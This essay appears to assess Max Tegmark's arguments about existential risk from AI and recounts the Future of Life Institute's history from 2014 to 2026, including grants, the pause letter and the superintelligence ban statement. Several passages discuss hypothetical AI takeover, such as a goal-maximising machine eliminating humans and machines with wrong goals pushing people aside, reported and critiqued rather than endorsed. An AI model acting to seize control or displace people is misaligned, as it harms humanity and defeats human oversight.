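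Tegmark goes further in the 2014 paper than in the book's excerpt, arguing that a fully precise goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged. A machine could maximise some physical quantities without ambiguity, but we would not like the results. Maximising entropy would produce a uniform universe in which nothing happens. The total amount of consciousness may be definable, but maximising it might mean preferring ten billion people in agony to nine billion happy ones. Humans are not the best solution to any such problem, so a machine with a rigorously defined goal could do better by eliminating us.

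This conclusion follows only if goals must be rigorously defined to survive an increase in intelligence. People pursue fairness and friendship all their lives without defining them for every arrangement of particles. Tegmark shows that nobody can guarantee a machine would do the same, which is a good reason for research but doesn't make our elimination likely.

### What would be lost

Tegmark thinks meaning comes from observers, so the stakes of human extinction depend on whether there are any others. He told Fridman he guesses there are none, at least none with telescopes. Nobody knows the chance that a given planet produces technological life, so he treats every power of ten for that chance as about equally likely. The distance to our nearest neighbours is then as likely to be around 10¹⁶ metres, roughly a light year, as 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. We would have noticed anyone much closer than 10¹⁶ metres,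 and anyone beyond 10²⁶ metres is outside the observable universe.

But the powers of ten go on forever past 10²⁶, so spreading the probability evenly over them puts nearly all of it beyond the observable universe. If he had stopped the range at the edge of the observable universe, the same method would have put our neighbours inside it. The result comes mostly from the choice of range, so the cosmic stakes are much less certain than the danger to people on Earth.

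Tegmark still wants humanity to develop powerful technology. In *Our Next Billion Years* (Tegmark, 2017), he argues that without it we will certainly go extinct, whether from an asteroid, a supervolcano or the ageing sun. The technology could also let life spread across the cosmos. A shell of habitats around the sun at the Earth's distance would have about 500 million times the Earth's surface area. But the same technology could kill us sooner, so he wants us to plan its development carefully.

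AI also differs from the other dangers because machines would remain after humanity was gone. In Edge's *Life As We Know It*, Tegmark asks whether we would see advanced machines as our descendants or our conquerors. He thinks a gradual transition that kept our most cherished goals would be like having a child who outdoes you. In 2017 he told the Future of Life Institute that consciousness is a distraction when judging danger, since nobody being chased by a heat-seeking missile cares whether it has feelings. But he thinks consciousness matters a great deal to how bad it would be for machines to replace us. He told Fridman that his worst nightmare is "a play for empty benches", a universe full of impressive machines that experience nothing.

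### Reasonable doubt and probability

Tegmark's rule from the MIRI interview requires only reasonable doubt that a danger can't kill everyone, so it leaves out how likely that outcome is. In his own example, nuclear winter, everyone dies only if countries fight an all-out war, the soot cools the summers drastically, harvests fail, and the aftermath kills the survivors everywhere, including in places far from the worst cooling.

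Suppose each of these four steps has a one in two chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 16. If each has a one in ten chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Both cases pass Tegmark's rule, but a government deciding what to spend would treat them very differently. AI also passes, as does almost any new technology that nobody fully understands.

In the Edge essay, Tegmark wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, we should spend at least 1% of GDP on studying it and deciding what to do. The first percentage doesn't determine the second, because what a society should spend depends on how much danger the money would remove, and a singularity might turn out well. But even someone who rejects his formula could think humanity spends far too little on the major threats to the planet, which he estimated received less than a millionth of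 its resources in total.

When the institute's interviewer asked in 2017 why anyone should worry about unlikely outcomes, Tegmark replied that he and most of his AI colleagues didn't consider human-level AI unlikely. That was a stronger answer than the rule, though it gave no probability of disaster. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) cited a finding that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. These estimates are opinions that can't be checked against a record of past cases, but they are at least the kind of number the argument requires.

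### Does what we do make a difference?

The title of Danaylov's episode with Tegmark, "What We Do Makes a Difference", implies that the outcome is still open, but Frank Tipler thinks physics has already settled it. Danaylov's favourite line from his conversation with Tipler, quoted in *Frank J. Tipler* (Danaylov, 2013), was "If the laws of physics be for us, who can be against us?" Tipler (2012) argues in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* that the known laws of physics require a singularity, and that it is good because life can't survive without one. Tipler adds that an ethical system built into rationality will stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so".

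Tegmark also thinks life needs advanced technology to last, but he believes physics allows the good outcome without guaranteeing it. His position is stronger, because even if life needs a singularity to survive, it only follows that one will happen if something guarantees life's survival, and ordinary physics doesn't. The two men also disagree about ethics. Tegmark traces concepts like "good" and "meaningful" to human evolution, so he sees no reason to assume that a machine would discover them by being rational.

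Hanson's forecast challenges the title more seriously because it relies on competition. Economic Rockstar's *The Age of Em by Robin Hanson* summarises the forecast, in which engineers scan a human brain, run a copy on a fast computer, train it for a job and then copy it a million times. Once copies are cheap, perhaps within a century, they displace people from most work. This can happen without society choosing it, as long as employers prefer cheaper workers.

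In Singularity Weblog's *The Age of Em*, Danaylov objected that in the resulting future votes are for sale, leisure is taxed, and humanity has either starved or become "a tool of our tools". These are reasons to resist such a future, but they don't make it less likely. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark questions how likely it is. Evolution had to make brains that assemble and repair themselves, so he suspects there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than copying a brain. AI has since advanced very quickly without brain emulation, which supports him on that point. Competition could still push companies to build other kinds of AI faster than is safe.

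### The sceptics

Danaylov's interview with Chomsky, *Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013), appeared on 5 October 2013. According to 33rd Square's *Noam Chomsky Calls The Singularity Science Fiction* (2013), Chomsky regarded Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM computers that won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as little more than public relations. In Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover*, he complains that he has heard for 60 years that computers would do this or that within six months. He says he would take the subject seriously when robots were as creative as a four-year-old.

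Chomsky was right that we learn little about general intelligence from a machine built to win one game. The blog post *Fair play for machines* (2013) replied that he had misread Alan Turing, who in 1950 called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Chomsky took this to mean that thinking machines didn't matter, though Turing cared about them a great deal. Tegmark's argument doesn't depend on whether machines can think, since it concerns only what they can accomplish. The long record of broken promises about AI is also poor evidence now. Tegmark told Fridman that a machine able to find a proof like that of Fermat's Last Theorem by itself would probably be quite close to AGI, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

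Hanson's review of *Life 3.0* makes a better case, because he accepts that machines may one day surpass us and disputes how it would happen:

- The opening story needs a program that becomes intelligent in general and only then picks up particular skills, with little data or hardware. People don't learn like that. Students are famously bad at applying what they learn in one setting to another.
- Technology has mostly advanced gradually, and leading teams have rarely been far ahead of their rivals. Even humans, with their new abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, took roughly a million years to take over.
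- Tegmark argues that one machine would end up in control partly because human societies have coordinated over ever larger distances. A slow trend of that kind doesn't imply a quick takeover.
- When Tegmark asks doubters to be humble about how little we know, he gives them no reason to believe his own scenario.

Hanson also thinks it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before trying to prevent more of them. He told AI Impacts in September 2019, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, since we would know more later and the money had other uses. Tegmark replies in the book that people could learn from mistakes with fire, but some technologies are so powerful that a single accident would outweigh all their benefits.

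Hanson's objections seriously weaken the story of one team and one sudden leap. Today's leading AI systems took enormous amounts of data and hardware to train, and several companies are close competitors. But the same systems have broad abilities, which fits his picture less well. The basic worry also doesn't depend on a takeover within days, because several machines with the wrong goals, improving over years, could still push people aside. A slower pace would give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, so the risk is lower if Hanson is right about speed.

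### The argument in 2026

In 2017 Tegmark mostly asked for research and a wide public conversation. His recent statements focus more on law. On 27 February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that safety and basic rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write red lines into law.

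## The Future of Life Institute, from its founding to 2026

Tegmark now lobbies for AI laws through the Future of Life Institute, which began in 2014 with five founders and no paid staff. The founders were Tegmark; his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who already funded groups working on existential risk. The institute now has more than 35 employees and has moved from asking for more research to asking for a ban on superintelligence.

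### From complaining to organising

The institute held its public launch in an MIT auditorium on 24 May 2014 (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel on the benefits and risks of future technology. Two of the five speakers were geneticists, and a third, Andrew McAfee, discussed the economic effects of digital technology. Frank Wilczek, who had signed the newspaper warning about AI three weeks earlier, spoke about autonomous weapons and near-term AI, and Tallinn spoke about long-term AI.

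Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported that the new institute's mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future. The mission statement didn't mention AI.

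In 2022, Tegmark told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, why he had moved into organising. He had often complained that people weren't taking AI safety seriously. Then he made a New Year's resolution, "put up or shut up", to stop complaining about anything unless he spent some time trying to fix it. He said this led him to start the institute and hold its first conference. He dated the resolution to 1 January 2015, which must be wrong, since the institute was already seven months old and the conference guests arrived the next day. New Year 2014 would fit both events.

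### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Nearly 80 people attended the conference, held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as well as Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on law, the economy, and how and when researchers might create human-level AI. The organisers put off questions about machines' goals until a separate session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", whose speakers included Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky were on its panel. Robin Hanson, who later attacked Tegmark's version of the intelligence explosion, was on the economics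 panel.

In the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes the aim as moving the conversation "from worrying to working". People who disagreed about how worried to be might still agree on research that could start right away.

The open letter that came out of the meeting took the same approach, calling for more research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial" and adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed research directions in law, economics, computer security and other fields. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reports over 70 initial signatories. More than 11,000 people have now signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They include Stephen Hawking, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and three pioneers of modern AI,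 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

The letter mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, which probably helps explain why so many prominent researchers signed it. Their signatures show only that they agreed the research was worth doing, which is a much weaker claim than that AI could kill everyone.

Four days later the institute announced that Musk was giving it $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Tegmark calls the announcement of the gift the climax of the San Juan conference, where the organisers circulated the letter, so Musk had probably seen it there.

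### The first grants

Nearly 300 teams applied for the money. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 of them to receive about $7 million, though it now gives the total as $6.5 million. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes the projects, which included:

- Three projects on learning what people want by watching what they do. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best plan. Owain Evans proposed methods that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad route planning.
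- A project by Thomas Dietterich, president of the main association of AI researchers, on "unknown unknowns", meaning situations that a system's designers never anticipated. His system would first rule out unsafe actions, and only then look for the most useful one. It would ask people for help when it was out of its depth.
- A project by Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, on machines that do what a human operator would have done if someone had asked. This would be cheaper than asking every time and might be safer than giving the machine a fixed goal, but it could fail if the machine predicted the operator wrongly.
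- Work on explaining AI decisions, on legal liability when autonomous systems cause harm, on the economic effects of AI, and on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control".
- A policy research centre led by Bostrom at Oxford together with Cambridge. The institute recommended $1.5 million for it, more than a fifth of the total.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, paid $1,186,000 of this. It wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Musk had capped his share of the round at $6 million and spread it evenly over three years, which made one-year and two-year projects hard to fund. The extra money solved that problem and paid for some teams that would otherwise not have received grants.

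### What the first year achieved

The meeting, the letter and the grants worked well together. At the meeting, researchers from companies and universities who might have avoided the subject saw that their peers took it seriously. The letter made this agreement public and gave Musk a reason to donate that didn't depend on his own opinion of AI. Applicants then knew from the list of research directions what to propose. With a grant, a professor who wanted to work on AI safety could pay a student to do it.

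The best evidence of the effect is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). By then grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals, a fairly direct route from the letter to public money. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

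According to the update, staff thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more were promising enough that they might have funded them directly. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. These recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. The staff had also become more worried that academics were describing research they already planned to do as AI safety. Many budgets were small, averaging about $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of one graduate student.

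The institute advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading universities withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few projects were on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems.

The institute's first year probably helped make AI safety a subject that ordinary academics could get funding for. It is much less clear that the research made AI safer. The field would also have grown somewhat without the institute, because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014 and AI was improving quickly.

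### Principles, weapons and the European law

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. Participants produced 23 principles covering research, ethics and longer-term issues. One recommends that teams cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Bengio, LeCun and many other AI researchers signed the principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, California's legislature unanimously endorsed them in August 2018, and they may have influenced later international guidelines. But there was no way to enforce them, and AI companies went on to compete much harder than the principle about cutting corners recommends.

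The institute was also campaigning against nuclear and autonomous weapons when Danaylov interviewed Tegmark in 2018. It had rallied 3,700 scientists behind the 2017 United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons. It gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, the naval officer whose obscurity had annoyed Tegmark. *Slaughterbots*, its short film about small drones that hunt people down, has had over 100 million views. In summer 2018 it published a pledge, now signed by over 5,000 people and organisations, that no machine should decide to take a human life.

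The institute's work on European law was less visible but may have mattered more. In June 2020 it sent the European Commission a letter, with just over 120 signatures, asking it to consider future AI capabilities when writing its rules. Tegmark testified to the European Parliament in March 2022 about general-purpose AI, meaning systems usable for many different tasks. The EU's final AI Act covers these systems, as the institute wanted. It is hard to say how much the institute influenced this, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have put general-purpose AI on legislators' agenda anyway.

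### The pause letter

Tegmark had hoped that powerful AI would be difficult to build and that researchers would understand how it worked. Instead, companies were getting remarkable results from "humongous black boxes" by adding data and computing power. In his 2022 interview for 80,000 Hours, published by Wiblin and Harris, he called this the worst-case scenario and found it "hard to envision" humanity deciding to stop for a while to make AI safe.

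Less than nine months later, in March 2023, the institute published a letter calling for just that. It wanted AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and to use the time to agree on safety rules. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. *The case for halting AI development* summarises a podcast recorded a few hours before the letter was published, in which Tegmark argued that AGI was closer than most safety researchers thought. He said that training a model on something as simple as predicting the next word had produced surprisingly general abilities, and that small improvements to inefficient models were bringing large gains.

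The signatories included Musk, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Some had reservations. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more concerned about propaganda than extinction.

No leading company paused. Musk, who had predicted this, founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. But the letter started a worldwide debate and made the institute much better known to politicians. That October, Senator Chuck Schumer invited Tegmark to a forum on AI regulation.

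### A ban on superintelligence, and grades for companies

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, goes further than a pause and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By September 2026 it had 134,015 signatures. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. Companies have continued to build more capable systems.

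The institute puts pressure on companies more directly through its AI Safety Index, started in December 2024, in which outside experts grade each company. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control. The experts rely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a secretive company can get a worse grade than its practices deserve, which gives companies a reasonable incentive to publish more.

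In March 2026 the institute organised the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which repeats the call for a ban and adds two demands that would be easier to put into law: compulsory safety testing before consumers can use a product, and criminal liability for executives responsible for prohibited systems or catastrophic harm. Bannon and Rice again gave their support, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. More than a million people had signed by September.

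Also in March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. In September 2026 the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for talks on an autonomous weapons treaty to begin in November. It also held a conference in New Orleans that included faith leaders, who had no session of their own in Puerto Rico. The institute now seems to seek political allies more than the approval of AI researchers.

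### The critics

The pause letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and several of that paper's authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring the harm AI was already doing was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Tegmark had answered part of this in his 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute. He said people should obviously work on both, because anyone who can't build a laptop that doesn't crash won't be able to build a superintelligence that does what they want. The letter also warned about propaganda and lost jobs, and the Florida project deals with people AI products are harming now. But Mitchell also objected to the priorities, and attention is limited. Most newspaper space given to extinction doesn't go to problems such as biased hiring software. Her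 complaint about questionable ideas looks weaker now, since AI has improved at least as fast as the letter warned it might.

Another objection is that nobody can enforce a pause, and a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. The letter proposed that all the developers stop together and that governments step in if they didn't. Tegmark also points to biologists, who he thinks have done the best job of any scientists at refusing to do certain things with their knowledge. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because few biologists were giving up a product worth billions.

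A ban on superintelligence is in one way harder to enforce than the pause was. Inspectors could compare a new system with GPT-4, but to enforce a ban they would need to recognise a dangerous system before anyone had built it. A ban would probably have to limit the computing power used in training, since the largest data centres are difficult to hide. The US and China would both have to accept such limits. The statement leaves all of this to governments, as petitions normally do, so the signatures show support for the goal but not for any particular way of reaching it.

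Critics also worry that large donors shape the institute's agenda. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* counts about 1,500 donations up to December 2022. But one donor, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, more than sixty times Musk's gift. The institute used some of this for a $25 million grant programme on existential risk.

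In 2015 a review panel chose the grants, and Musk's conditions concerned timing and the amount for the first round. The panel included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was then an adviser to the other donor, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy believed that ten proposals reached the second round because of his support, and four of those won grants. The panel still had to approve them, and Open Philanthropy's staff thought his advice was good, but a donor did influence which research went ahead. Buterin's gift makes the institute less dependent on any future donor, including the AI companies it criticises, and could let it keep campaigning for years even if few other people wanted to fund it.

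The institute's most embarrassing episode came in January 2023, when the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that the institute had learned of the paper's views during its checks, a few months after making the offer, and had immediately withdrawn it. If so, the checks worked, but a quick look at the newspaper beforehand would have prevented the offer.
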